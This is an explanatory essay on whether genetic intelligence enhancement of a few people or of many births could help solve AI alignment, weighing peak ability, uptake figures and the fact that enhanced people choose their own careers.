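# Enhancing a few people or many: intelligence enhancement as an AI safety plan when people choose their own careers

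## Why smarter people are proposed as an answer to AI risk, and why their career choices matter

Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence want to raise human intelligence, mostly by genetic means at conception, so that a more able generation can solve problems that researchers cannot solve now. The main problem is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, and to keep pursuing them once it is more capable than they are. Under the proposal, governments would first stop or delay the development of AI that could outthink humanity. Parents would then use genetic techniques to have children with higher expected ability, and some of those children would grow up to work on these problems. Writers on the subject call the second step human intelligence amplification, or reprogenetics where it works through parents' choices about their future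 children's genomes.

### The proposal and the people behind it

The best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has studied AI risk for two decades. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, explain their reasons in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Alignment seems possible to them, but they argue that people working on it cannot tell a real solution from one that merely feels right, much as alchemists kept believing they were close to making gold. Unlike alchemists, people who build a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, might not get a second try. So Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers "one or two steps" beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John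 von Neumann, people who would catch their own rationalizations and expect an idea to work only when it does.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue against having AI do this research because an AI that could solve a problem the best humans can't would be capable enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer. Enhanced humans would at least start with ordinary human motives. But Yudkowsky and Soares do not think enhanced researchers could win a race against the AI companies. The plan needs many such researchers, with years or decades to work, so frontier AI would have to be shut down first. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the plan the most promising of several options for the time after a shutdown, but very uncertain.

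Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician, turned to intelligence enhancement after seven years at MIRI trying to solve AI alignment directly. According to Mother Jones (2026), he concluded that nobody alive is smart enough to solve the problem. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which argues for developing human embryo editing and has no connection with the university. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he set the goal of creating "many people" whose ability lies further above the average than that of anyone now living. His later *FAQ: isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* (2026) compares pausing AI development without progress towards a lasting solution to bailing out a boat without patching the hull. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas.) He proposes enhancement as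 a way to reach a lasting solution, which need not come through alignment alone. A more able generation might also find ways to keep a ban in force, or amplify human ability so far that nobody needs AGI.

Two pseudonymous writers on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, hope for less. In *How to Make Superbabies* (2025), GeneSmith and kman call genetically enhanced children a "backup plan" in case alignment proves too hard. They think there is a more than 50% chance that AI takes over before the first such children grow up. They guess that gene editing would affect the outcome in perhaps 10–20% of futures, those in which AGI is slow to arrive or a war or an AI disaster delays it. They still consider the work worth funding, because they think tens to hundreds of millions of dollars would buy real progress.

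These opinions are not independent. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen, writing under the forum name tsvibt, lists first among his reasons that Yudkowsky says so. Some people who take AI risk seriously also disagree. One is the blogger beren, whose objection is stated in the title of *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025). Others object to the technology itself. When Benson-Tilsen proposed it to the effective altruism movement in *New cause area* (2026), commenters raised the history of eugenics and the possibility of a society split between enhanced and unenhanced groups.

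### How the genetic methods work

All of the methods rest on polygenic scores. Thousands of common genetic variants affect intelligence, each very slightly. Researchers estimate the effect of each variant by comparing the DNA and test results of very large numbers of people, then add up the effects of the variants in a given genome to get its score. The score predicts any one child's intelligence only weakly. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* cites a score that accounts for a little over 12% of the differences in IQ between people, and such scores may partly reflect family circumstances that correlate with the genes.

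Embryo selection is the simplest use of a score, and the only one now on sale. A couple undergoing in vitro fertilization (IVF) has a clinic test a few cells from each embryo, and they implant the one with the best prediction. A typical IVF cycle gives about five embryos, as *Superbabies: putting the pieces together* points out, and none of five is likely to be one in a million. More embryos help surprisingly little. GeneSmith and kman calculate an expected gain, meaning the average rise in ability, of about 2 IQ points from choosing between two embryos, 6 points from ten, and only 11.5 from two hundred. Selection can do no more than pick among the combinations that chance has dealt. (The startup Nucleus Genomics advertises a figure of 14 points, which Komando (2026) examines in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find...* That is a difference between embryos, which is not the same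 as a gain over the child the parents would have had anyway.)

Germline editing changes the DNA at chosen places in an egg, a sperm or a very early embryo. Every cell of the resulting person carries the change, and their descendants may inherit it. GeneSmith and kman estimate that 500 well-chosen edits would put a child about 50 IQ points above its parents, while choosing the best of 500 embryos would add about 12. They reached the 50-point figure by ranking known variants and summing their estimated effects, which assumes that the effects still add up in a combination no one has ever carried. But they think a fresh embryo can take only perhaps five edits. To make hundreds, researchers would have to edit stem cells in the laboratory and then grow an embryo from them, which they had done in mice but not in monkeys when the essay was written. In June 2026, Tangermann reported in *Scientists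 Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that a Columbia University team had edited human embryos at two sites, with no pregnancy intended. Companies in the field say they want to correct disease genes. One example is Origin Genomics, covered in Stein (2026), *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*. The United States, Britain, the European Union and Australia all prohibit editing embryos for reproduction.

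Iterated embryo selection gets around the limit on ordinary selection by repeating it. Laboratory workers would score a batch of embryos, take stem cells from the best, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine them into a new batch with reshuffled genes. Several generations of selection could pass in a few years, with no child born until the last. Carl Shulman described the method in 2009, and beren treats it as the typical route to people far more intelligent than anyone alive. The method depends on making working human eggs and sperm from stem cells, which startups such as Conception and Ovelle have been trying to do.

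Benson-Tilsen expects gene editing to have much smaller effects in adults than at conception, because many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by adulthood and the edits would never reach many brain cells. Most discussion therefore focuses on conception, even though editing adults would avoid the maturation lag, the 20 to 25 years between an enhanced birth and useful research.

### Why a small shift matters most at the extremes

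Scores on an intelligence test follow a bell curve, with most people near the average and fewer further out. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread. Test makers set the average IQ at 100 and one SD at 15 points, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Roughly one person in 44 scores above 130 (two SDs above average), and about one in 30,000 scores above 160 (four SDs). The goal in Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* is seven SDs above average. He puts the natural frequency of such people at one in a trillion, which is far rarer than one among all the people who have ever lived.

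The IQ curve falls so steeply at its upper end that people just short of a very high score greatly outnumber those above it, so a small gain for everyone would carry many people past that score. Height works the same way. If every man grew by three centimetres, the number above today's average would rise modestly, but the number over seven feet would multiply. If average IQ rose by 5 points with no change in the spread, the share of people above 100 would grow by about a quarter, the share above 130 would double, and the share above 160 would roughly quadruple.

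Enhancement could put more people at the far end of the ability distribution either by raising many people's ability a little or by raising a few people's ability a lot. Which is better depends partly on the ability threshold, the level a person needs to contribute to the hardest alignment problems. Nobody knows where that threshold is. A modest shift across many births would add many candidates if thousands of living people already reach the threshold, but almost none if no one ever has.

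IQ is also an uncertain guide at seven SDs above the mean, because a score ranks a person against other people and there are no others at that level to rank against. Benson-Tilsen calls IQ "a very imperfect but measurable and sufficient proxy" for the ability to solve hard problems. That may be right in the range where tests work. Beyond that range, a figure like 205 is a score predicted from a genome, and we can only guess what such a person could do.

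### The children will choose for themselves

Even if the genetics works, a child born with exceptional ability will become an adult with her own tastes and loyalties. She may prefer medicine, music or finance to alignment, or she may like building AI. GeneSmith and kman write of having "THAT generation" solve the control of superintelligence, but its members will choose their own careers. Two kinds of career matter most here. Alignment work is research or policy work aimed at making advanced AI safe, or at stopping it until it can be made safe. Capabilities work makes AI systems more powerful, and an enhanced person who goes into it may leave the world worse off by the proponents' own standards. tsvibt grants that many of the added smart people would do capabilities work, though he still expects the net effect to be good.

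Yudkowsky and Soares say that modestly enhanced people would pose no great "human alignment" problem because they would share everyone else's emotions and brain architecture, although a group with the power to build a superintelligence might still be tempted to seize control. Even if they are right, the career problem remains, because a thoroughly kind person could choose to spend her life treating sick children instead of working on AI risk.

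A plan also can't solve this problem by forcing people to work on alignment. In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen insists on a "motivational firewall" between his own reason for wanting the technology, which is AI risk, and what it offers to parents. Without one, he fears, some supposed benefit to humanity would become an excuse for pressing people into reproductive choices. The same reasoning applies to the children, whose inability to consent is listed in his *Overview* among the problems of germline engineering. So any plan worth comparing must let people choose their own careers, without a parent, funder or government assigning them, and can help alignment only through those who decide to work on it.

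### Targeted and population-wide enhancement

That condition weakens some plans more than others. Targeted enhancement produces a small number of very able people and needs some of them to do alignment work. Population-wide enhancement raises ability across many births and relies on the alignment share, the fraction of sufficiently able people who go into the field of their own accord. The two differ in the number of births, the size of the gain, and how far success depends on identifiable people. A plan that enhances ten children depends on people who could be listed by name, and it fails if all ten become musicians. With a million enhanced children, no single decision matters, but the plan then depends entirely on an alignment share that may be very small and that nobody controls.

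These are poles, and the actual proposals sit between them or off to one side.

| Plan | Number of people | Size of gain | Dependence on identifiable people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted enhancement | Few | Several SDs | High |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A "crack team" in one passage, "a large number" in another | A step or two past Einstein or von Neumann | Fairly high: visibly altruistic people in a well-designed institution |
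| GeneSmith and kman | "A single generation", size not given | About 50 points from 500 edits | Low |
| Benson-Tilsen | As many as parents choose to have | Up to about 7 SDs | Low |
| Population-wide enhancement | Very many | Can be a fraction of an SD | Very low |

Benson-Tilsen wants both a very large gain in intelligence and a great many births, which shows that the dimensions can vary independently. In the *FAQ* he argues that wisdom, curiosity, persistence and sanity are probably even harder to raise than intelligence. If alignment requires these traits, they will have to arise by chance, which is more likely with many births. An inclination to work on alignment would also have to arise by chance.

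## The case for a small number of extremely able people

More births give rare combinations of traits more chances to occur, but kman guessed that for solving alignment "peak intelligence is a lot more important than sheer numbers of geniuses" (*All of kman's Comments + Replies*). This was a reply to momom2, who had commented on *How to Make Superbabies* and doubted that enhanced children would do much about AI risk. In momom2's view, they would be a small fraction of the population, so they would widen inequality without bringing the benefits of a generally more capable society.

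kman's reason is that somebody has to understand how to steer an AI more capable than any person, and nobody knows how to verify a proposed solution. Problems that are hard both to solve and to check gain little, kman thinks, from having more people work on them. A smarter population might coordinate and govern itself better, but that would help alignment mostly by buying time, and any plan that waits for enhanced children to grow up already assumes there is time. Adoption wide enough to bring those social benefits might also take decades longer. kman puts the chance that unenhanced people will align a superintelligence in time at under 10%.

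### Why extra people might add so little

If only someone above a certain level of ability can solve a problem, enlarging the population is a very inefficient way to get such a person. If ability follows a bell curve, the most able of eight billion people should be a little over six SDs above average. Doubling the population would raise that by about a tenth of an SD, or 1.5 IQ points. The population would have to be about a hundred times as large before it could be expected to include one person at seven SDs.

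Somebody also has to check which proposals are right. Suppose that 100 teams each propose a solution and five of them are right. Reviewers accept nine in ten of the right proposals, but also one in ten of the wrong ones. They would accept four or five right proposals and nine or ten wrong ones, so an accepted proposal would have about a one in three chance of being right. Doubling the number of teams would double the number of accepted proposals without changing that chance. Better reviewers, who accepted only one in a hundred of the wrong proposals, would raise it to about four in five. In most fields, a wrong proposal would fail when somebody tried it and do little harm, but Yudkowsky and Soares fear that alignment researchers may get only one try.

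However, if ordinary reviewers made their mistakes independently, the field could require two of them to approve each proposal, and the pair would also let through only one wrong proposal in a hundred. Using more reviewers would then work almost as well as using abler ones. The case for peak ability therefore depends on the further assumption that ordinary reviewers tend to be fooled by the same things. The alchemists in Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison were fooled in the same way, so a thousand more of them would not have helped.

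### Fields that turned on a few people, and fields that did not

General relativity is probably the best case of a field that depended on one person. Albert Einstein began work on it in 1907 and finished the equations in November 1915. Marcel Grossmann helped with the mathematics, and David Hilbert was close behind at the end, but he had started from Einstein's ideas after hearing him lecture that summer. Few other physicists were working on the problem. Without Einstein the theory might have come decades later, and adding ten competent physicists would probably not have made up for his absence. But general relativity was easier to check than a solution to alignment would be. It accounted for an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers tested its prediction about starlight during the eclipse of 1919. The case therefore supports what kman says about solving hard problems but has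 little bearing on verifying the solutions.

Other great ideas had more than one discoverer. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus, and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection before Charles Darwin had published it. These discoveries took very able people, but no particular person was indispensable.

But large groups can solve some hard problems. About a hundred mathematicians classified the finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of one branch of algebra. Their proof runs to more than 10,000 pages, most of it written between the 1950s and the early 1980s. They could share the work because the proof split into cases that different people could prove separately, though a handful of them, including John Thompson and Michael Aschbacher, did far more than an equal share. Even with that many experts, the proof was poorly checked. Leaders of the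 project announced it complete in the early 1980s, but it had a serious gap that Aschbacher and Stephen Smith did not close until 2004. Whether alignment can be split up in this way is an open question, and the choice between enhancing a few people and enhancing many depends a lot on the answer.

The cases most like alignment, where an answer was hard to check, are not very encouraging for kman. Newton was as able as any scientist in history, and he wrote about a million words on alchemy without finding out that it was hopeless. Chemistry began to make progress in the following century largely because Antoine Lavoisier and others carefully weighed what went into a reaction and what came out. In 2012 the number theorist Shinichi Mochizuki posted a 500-page claimed proof of the famous abc conjecture, and other experts struggled for years even to follow it. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix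 reported that a central step fails. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood. Someone who believes in peak ability can point out that it took a mathematician of Scholze's rank to locate the trouble. But Mochizuki is brilliant too, and at least one side was confidently wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer, since they want people who surpass Einstein specifically at catching their own rationalizations. Perhaps seven SDs of ability would bring that skill, but Newton's example suggests that it doesn't come automatically with the kind of ability we have seen so far.

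### Why seven standard deviations

Benson-Tilsen explains the target of seven SDs in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He expects that getting safely through the creation of AGI will require solving philosophical problems that the people now alive can't solve in the few decades available. A person six SDs above average is one in a billion, so the present population should already include a few, and he therefore aims one SD higher. He aims no higher than that because each further change to the process that creates humans adds risk he considers unnecessary. This is a reason to think that six SDs is too low, but it isn't evidence that seven is enough. If the obstacle is verification or finding the right starting idea, perhaps no number of SDs would be enough.

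The target would also be technically hard to reach. A genetic score that explains 12% of the variation in IQ has a correlation with IQ of about 0.35, the square root of 0.12. Selection that raises the score by ten SDs therefore raises expected IQ by only a little over three SDs, or about 50 points. Benson-Tilsen thinks laboratories could achieve those ten SDs of selection for very roughly $100,000 and a few months' work. They would use iterated meiotic selection, which is like iterated embryo selection but uses cultured cells instead of embryos. Nobody can yet do this in human cells. By the same arithmetic, a child of average parents would need about 20 SDs of selection to reach the target, or ten SDs on a score that explains about half the variation in IQ. Editing the brains of adults would fall short, since Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling for that is two or three SDs.

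kman has the same goal, "more like +7 SDs", and doesn't expect the effects of variants to keep adding up as far as 20. Yet in *How to Make Superbabies* GeneSmith and kman advise against pushing the first generation much outside natural human variation, because data on side effects at such extremes are limited. Both positions are reasonable, but they don't fit together well. If the first children stay within the natural range, those at seven SDs will have to wait until doctors have seen how the first ones turned out, which adds years to a plan that is already slow. GeneSmith and kman also warn that a record predisposition to genius would not guarantee a genius, since many people with exceptionally high IQs never make a major discovery.

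Several commenters doubt that the gains would be as large as the models predict. In a comment on *How to Make Superbabies*, jimrandomh compared variants that affect the brain to settings on a machine-learning system. If a variant helps by raising a setting that is slightly too low, combining many variants that raise the same setting could overshoot the best value. Donald Hobson described a pessimistic scenario in which the best possible genome is only about three SDs better than the typical one. Hobson also suspected that none of a thousand clones of von Neumann would match him, because so much of his ability came from luck in development and upbringing.

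kman answered the general worry with data. If evolution had already found the best settings and only harmful new mutations made people differ, then the rarer version of a variant should usually be the one that lowers intelligence, and kman saw no clear pattern of that kind. The commenter LGS made a narrower complaint about the statistics. kman had corrected an estimate of how much of the variation in IQ common variants explain, from 45% down to 30%, and LGS calculated that this and one other correction meant the predicted gains from editing were about 50% too high. If so, the 50 points promised from 500 edits would be about 34.

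Disputes like these are a bigger problem for a plan that needs seven SDs than for one that needs a third of an SD. Nobody has observed a person with a genome as extreme as the first plan requires, whereas millions of people already have genomes that are slightly better than average.

### Why "many" matters

A plan concerned only with peak ability could stop at a dozen children. Benson-Tilsen has good reasons to want more than that. He asks for "many people" at seven SDs, which makes his plan less targeted.

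One difficulty is that these people would choose their own careers. Noosphere89, another commenter, asked how anyone would get them to work on alignment, and pointed out that Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers, two of the best living mathematicians, had made their names in other fields. kman expected that a "good chunk" of people at seven SDs would conclude on their own that AI risk was the most important problem. Some might just want to think about math puzzles, but kman would be surprised if they all did. Noosphere89 thought some persuasion would still be necessary, and guessed that at most 300 to 500 new researchers would join over 15 to 25 years.

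Noosphere89 considered that figure disappointing. But if kman is right about peak ability, 300 people at a level that nobody has ever reached might be far more than the problem needs. The two commenters disagree more about how much each person would contribute than about how many would join. Both assume a large pool from which some will volunteer, though, and a pool of a dozen children could easily produce no volunteers.

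Safety is another reason. Noosphere89 was frightened by the thought of one person at seven to twelve SDs holding power over a large population. Another commenter, LWLW, worried that a small fraction of parents would choose to make their children more ruthless. kman answered that the ruthless ones would gain no big advantage among a whole group of people of roughly the same ability who knew about the problem. That defence works only if the group is large enough. Checking their research also requires a large enough group, because someone far more able than everyone else has no peers to review their work. Mochizuki's readers struggled with a much smaller gap.

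So Benson-Tilsen's plan combines the extreme gain of targeted enhancement with some of the safety in numbers of population-wide enhancement. It also has the requirements of both, since the technology must be far more powerful than anything that exists and thousands of parents must want it. Money may be easier to find. At Benson-Tilsen's rough price, the selection step for 10,000 children would cost about a billion dollars.

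### Starting with families who already worry about AI

Most new reproductive technologies begin with a few users. An earlier proposal on LessWrong treated this as an opportunity, although it looks like a weakness in any plan that depends on scale. According to the proposal, embryo selection will spread gradually and raise ability across the whole population if AGI is a very long way off. But if AGI arrives in the second half of this century, the only enhanced people old enough to matter will be the children of the first small group to use a strong method. On this view, advocates should try to ensure that this group consists of people who already take AI risk seriously.

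Enhancing a small number of people is appealing because no government has to adopt a programme and the public doesn't have to be convinced of anything. A similar argument has circulated among effective altruists, that creating a highly skilled core group would be much easier than getting a whole society to adopt genetic enhancement. The LessWrong author thought that a campaign to spread concern about alignment could backfire if it drew attention to selection for intelligence and politicians responded with a ban. GeneSmith disagreed about publicity, mainly because people who build AI systems would benefit from understanding how hard alignment is.

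Children in these families might also start with a higher expected IQ. GeneSmith and kman calculate that the gain from editing hardly depends on the parents' own IQ. If that holds, a 50-point gain would raise a child's expected IQ from 100 to 150 (3.3 SDs above average), or from 130 to 180 (5.3 SDs). Readers of a forum about AI research probably have well above average IQs, so their children could come much closer to Benson-Tilsen's target with the same technology.

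The methods they can buy today are much weaker. GeneSmith and kman report that the company Heliospect began offering parents selection worth about 3 to 7 IQ points. A few hundred families using it would have slightly cleverer children, but nobody's case for peak ability depends on gains that small. The early-adopter argument holds only if a strong method is available to the first group and is safe enough that careful parents would volunteer to go first.

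It is also unclear how many such parents there are. Vesoulis, in *Unnatural Selection*, describes technologists and investors who fund embryo-optimization startups in response to AI risk, but funding a startup is a much smaller step than using its methods to have a child. The plan also needs the children to share their parents' concerns, which families can encourage but can't ensure.

### Selecting for the disposition itself

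GeneSmith considered whether parents could also select for a disposition to do alignment work in the comments on the early-adopter proposal. GeneSmith had observed that a huge number of very smart people were already working hard to build unaligned AGI, so intelligence alone was clearly not sufficient. The crudest remedy GeneSmith could think of was a genetic study comparing people who work on reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) with people whose work increases it. A clinic could then score embryos for this disposition as it now scores them for intelligence.

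GeneSmith saw three obstacles. First, as far as GeneSmith knew, no one had studied whether the disposition is heritable, and if it isn't, there is nothing to select. Second, a useful score for most traits requires genetic data from at least half a million people, and far fewer than that work in AI safety. Researchers would have to study a stand-in, such as conscientiousness or concern for others, and nobody had shown that either one predicts who goes into the work. Third, GeneSmith asked what "weirdo parents" would choose this trait for a child. They would already have to believe that AI is a threat, which made the idea look circular.

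The proposal's author replied that such parents exist and that many of them read the forum. This answers the charge of circularity, at least for a small first group, but doesn't address the missing data. As a partial workaround for that, the author suggested starting from the genomes of people who care about existential risk and replacing their rare variants with common ones. If many common variants influence the disposition, as they do most traits, the children would keep their parents' inclination while gaining a great deal of intelligence. But this would require building whole genomes in the laboratory, and the author conceded that the point was moot if that was not feasible.

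Others would settle for good character. kman suggests selecting lightly for niceness, altruism and wisdom and treating the children well as they grow up, and expects that to be enough for most of them. A comment on *Genetic enhancement as a cause area*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, describes a method that needs no genetic score, in which those running the first projects would choose parents who score low on the "dark tetrad", a group of traits that includes narcissism and psychopathy. The commenter thought this could work even for traits that a standard genetic score would miss, as long as children still inherit some of the relevant genes' effect. Both ideas might reduce the chance of producing a genius who causes a disaster, but neither would steer anyone towards alignment work.

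GeneSmith was very nervous about governments enforcing selection for such traits, because it could go terribly wrong and would intrude on the most personal part of people's lives. The only strategy that seemed viable to GeneSmith was to raise intelligence and also change the ideas the children grow up among, so that more people see misaligned AI as a serious threat. Unenhanced people would have to do the persuading.

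## The case for raising ability across many births

If enough very able people are born, some should take up alignment work without any persuasion. If one in a thousand did so, a group of a dozen enhanced children would include no future alignment researchers about 99 times in 100. A group of 10,000 would include about ten, with less than one chance in 20,000 of including none. Parents would not have to raise a child for the work. They could want the technology for ordinary reasons, such as having a healthy child who does well at school, and might never have heard of AI risk.

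Enhancing many people would also provide a wider range of expertise. Alignment research draws on mathematics, computer science and philosophy, and an effort to stop AI development needs lawyers and diplomats. A commenter on *SRG 4*, the notes for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, pointed out that even a person three standard deviations above von Neumann would not have time to master every field.

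This reasoning depends on people choosing their careers independently, which is too optimistic. Enhancing many people protects the plan against one person's change of mind, but people of the same age grow up with the same news, salaries and fashions, and a change in the culture might lead thousands of them to avoid alignment work.

### How many births, and how large a gain

Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated how different combinations of gain and uptake (the share of births in which parents use the method) would affect a society. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), they concluded that selecting among ordinary IVF embryos would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next 50 years, but that making eggs and sperm from stem cells could bring very large changes. The table below summarizes their scenarios, which also appear in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*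 (2014).

| Uptake | Best of 2 embryos (4 points) | Best of 10 embryos (12 points) | Best of 100 embryos (19 points) | Iterated embryo selection (100+ points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.25% | Negligible in one generation | Negligible in one generation | A noticeable minority in the most selective jobs | Selected people dominate elite science, law, medicine and engineering |
| 10% | A slight advantage for a minority | Many Harvard undergraduates are enhanced; the second generation dominates demanding professions | Selected people dominate science, law, medicine and engineering in the first generation | "Posthumanity" |
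| Over 90% | Much less learning disability; people above high IQ thresholds more than double in the second generation | More education and income; a manyfold increase at the top in the second generation | IQs typical of eminent scientists become 10 or more times as common, and thousands of times in the second generation | "Posthumanity" |

Some arithmetic shows why the cells differ so much. In a country with 4 million births a year, slightly more than the United States has, about 130 of the people born each year would score above 160 without enhancement.

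At 0.25% uptake, parents would select 10,000 of the 4 million children. If each gained 4 IQ points, the country would have less than one extra person above 160. In this scenario, the smallest in the table, Bostrom expects the public controversy over selection to matter more than the children's added ability.

If 90% of parents used the same weak method, the number of people in the country with an IQ above 160 would nearly triple, from 130 to about 350, though each family would hardly notice the gain.

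A gain of 19 points at 90% uptake would put about 11,000 people above 160, raising the share of people at that level from one in 30,000 now to roughly one in 350.

A method with a large enough gain doesn't need mass uptake. Iterated embryo selection at 0.25% uptake, or 10,000 births, could do about as much as the 19-point method would across 3.6 million births. If the 10,000 selected children really averaged 100 points above everyone else, nearly all of them would score above 160. Bostrom expects such people to dominate elite science and the other leading professions, and adds "Intellectual Renaissance" with a question mark.

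But that equivalence holds only near 160, so choosing between a large gain and a large uptake means betting on the ability threshold for the hardest alignment problems. If the threshold is 190, iterated selection would supply about 7,500 people a year and the 19-point method about four. If it is 130, mass uptake of the 19-point method would put more than 800,000 people above it, compared with 10,000 for iterated selection.

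A plan can enhance many people without winning over most parents. Ten thousand children a year is a tiny share of births, but with that many, the plan would not depend on any one child's choices. According to Bostrom, laboratories would in principle need to complete iterated selection only once, because they could use the resulting cell lines to make very large numbers of embryos. He thinks that a large population enhanced this way, given suitable education and institutions, might amount to a "collective superintelligence", a group far more capable than any that exists now.

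Reusing the cell lines would have drawbacks. The children would not have the usual genetic relationship to the parents raising them, which Bostrom expects to put many families off. They would also be closely related to one another, so 10,000 children from the same few cell lines would differ less than 10,000 unrelated people. This weakens the case for large numbers, which depends partly on people being different.

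### How realistic the gains are

Most of the table's gains are larger than parents could get today. Bostrom's figures assume complete knowledge of the common genetic variants that have additive effects on intelligence. They match a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among one couple's embryos, which is half that of the general population. On average, the best of two embryos is 0.56 of these smaller standard deviations above the average for the couple's embryos, the best of ten is 1.54 above, and the best of a hundred is 2.51 above. Multiplying by 7.5 gives the 4, 12 and 19 points in the table.

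A real polygenic score captures only part of this spread. About half of the genetic variation in a population lies between children of the same parents, so the usable spread is 15 points times the square root of half the share of IQ variation that the score explains. A score that explains half the variation gives a spread of 7.5 points. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that common variants explain at least a third, which gives an upper limit of about 9 points from ten embryos. GeneSmith and kman's figure of 6 points corresponds to a score that explains about an eighth. Their *How to Make Superbabies* gives 10.5 points for the best of a hundred embryos, a little over half the figure in the table.

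Bostrom points out that parents would also want to select for other things, including health, looks and personality. If they gave equal weight to intelligence and one unrelated trait, they would lose about 30% of the gain in each, so a 12-point gain in intelligence would shrink to eight or nine. Iterated selection would ease this trade-off because it allows much more selection in total, which parents could divide among traits.

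The social predictions are even less certain, because they are guesses about how people and institutions would respond. Enhanced people would also achieve some of the predicted success by displacing others. Harvard, for example, admits about the same number of students each year however able the applicants are. Changing who holds the good jobs wouldn't help an alignment plan, which needs people who can do research that nobody could do before.

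One advantage of small gains across whole populations is that governments already know how to produce some of them without genetics. Iodine deficiency in childhood lowers intelligence for life, and Bostrom notes that adding iodine to table salt prevents it for a few cents per person per year. One commenter on *SRG 4* put the average benefit of such programmes at 3 to 4 IQ points. Another estimated that falling lead exposure may have added about 5 points among American teenagers between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. These gains are as large as the gain from choosing between two embryos, and nobody has to undergo IVF. But these measures can only prevent harm, so a well-nourished child with little lead exposure has little to gain from them.

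### Whether small gains add up

In *Three Ways to Advance Science* (2008), a short talk for *Nature*'s podcast, Bostrom had already argued for small gains spread over many people. He imagined a cheap and safe drug that improved all-round cognitive performance by 1%. Nobody would notice the difference in one person, but if all of the world's 10 million scientists took the drug, he argued, science would speed up by "roughly the same amount as adding 100,000 new scientists". He added that even Einstein or Darwin at their peak could not have contributed as much as the drug's inventor. *3 Ways to Advance Science* (2012), a reprint by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, changed "roughly" to "at least" and added that the true effect was probably much greater.

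The 100,000 figure is 1% of 10 million. To reach his conclusion, Bostrom also has to assume that a scientist who thinks 1% better produces about 1% more, and that a hundred such improvements are worth one additional scientist.

Research has diminishing returns. By the 2010s, the semiconductor industry needed about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of computer chips at the same pace. If scientific progress grew only with the square root of total research effort, a 1% increase in effort would speed up progress by about 0.5%. That would be true whether the effort came from better scientists or from more of them, so Bostrom's comparison still holds, but 100,000 extra scientists would speed up progress less than one might expect.

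Improving the scientists we have might even be better than hiring more, because new scientists need salaries, laboratories and supervisors, and some will duplicate each other's work. This is a reason to take the reprint's stronger wording seriously, at least for ordinary science.

The assumption fails when a problem requires someone above an ability threshold. If everyone gained one IQ point (only a loose equivalent of "1%", because the IQ scale has no true zero), the number of people above 160 would rise by about a third. Adding 1% more people would raise it by only 1%. So if 160 is enough, Bostrom's comparison greatly understates the drug's value. But if alignment needs someone seven SDs above average, an extra point for everyone would almost certainly still not produce such a person.

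Alignment may also be harder to divide up than most research. MIRI judged in *New Paper*, its announcement of Shulman and Bostrom's article, that work on building AGI is easier to split among many people than work on "Friendly AI", an older name for aligned AI. If so, small gains across millions of people might help the companies building AI more than they help alignment researchers, which is why MIRI could not say whether iterated embryo selection would help or hurt.

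The twentieth century provides a rough test of raising a whole population's scores. According to *SRG 4*, IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Over 50 years that comes to 15 points, or one SD. If the whole bell curve had shifted by that much, people who would have scored at least 160 on the old scale would have become more than 40 times as common, and it is hard to believe that the world gained 40 times as many geniuses. Much of the rise probably reflected better nutrition at the bottom and more practice with the kinds of puzzles on the tests. Genetic gains might be more genuine, since selection would work on the differences that separate able people from others today. Still, a rise in average scores is weak evidence of a rise in the kind of ability needed for alignment.

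### Benefits that need no alignment researchers

Raising ability across a population could reduce AI risk even if none of the enhanced people went into alignment work. Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, starts with the reasons people give for wanting AGI, such as cures for diseases, new technology and cheap goods. If millions of very able people were already producing these things, people would have less reason to gamble on AGI, and the public would have less sympathy for those who did. A richer society would also have more to spend on monitoring AI research, and more competent governments would be better at negotiating treaties.

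The argument from abundance is weaker than the argument about government. AI companies also want profits and a lead over their rivals, and more brilliant doctors would not remove either motive. The argument about government is stronger because a halt to AI development would depend on officials who can write effective rules and detect violations.

More people might also understand the danger. According to tsvibt, AI researchers can now tell themselves that their critics don't know the technology. That would be harder if many people who were plainly more able and better informed than the researchers nearly all said that AGI must not be built. They could be judges or physicists who never publish on alignment. He also hopes that more able leaders of AI companies would see the danger to themselves and stop. But he acknowledges that very clever people can deceive themselves. His argument also assumes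 that more able people would agree with him once they understood the subject. If they concluded that the risk was small, their authority would support the researchers instead.

His most distinctive claim is about what he calls the moral majority. He thinks most people don't want anyone to build AGI, but a few try anyway. Societies usually deal with such cases by having a large majority restrain a small minority. If only a few people had a powerful technology, they could use it to escape that restraint, or having it could lead them to start misbehaving. If everyone had it, the majority would become better at restraining the rest. He therefore claims this benefit for intelligence enhancement only if it is "made widely available".

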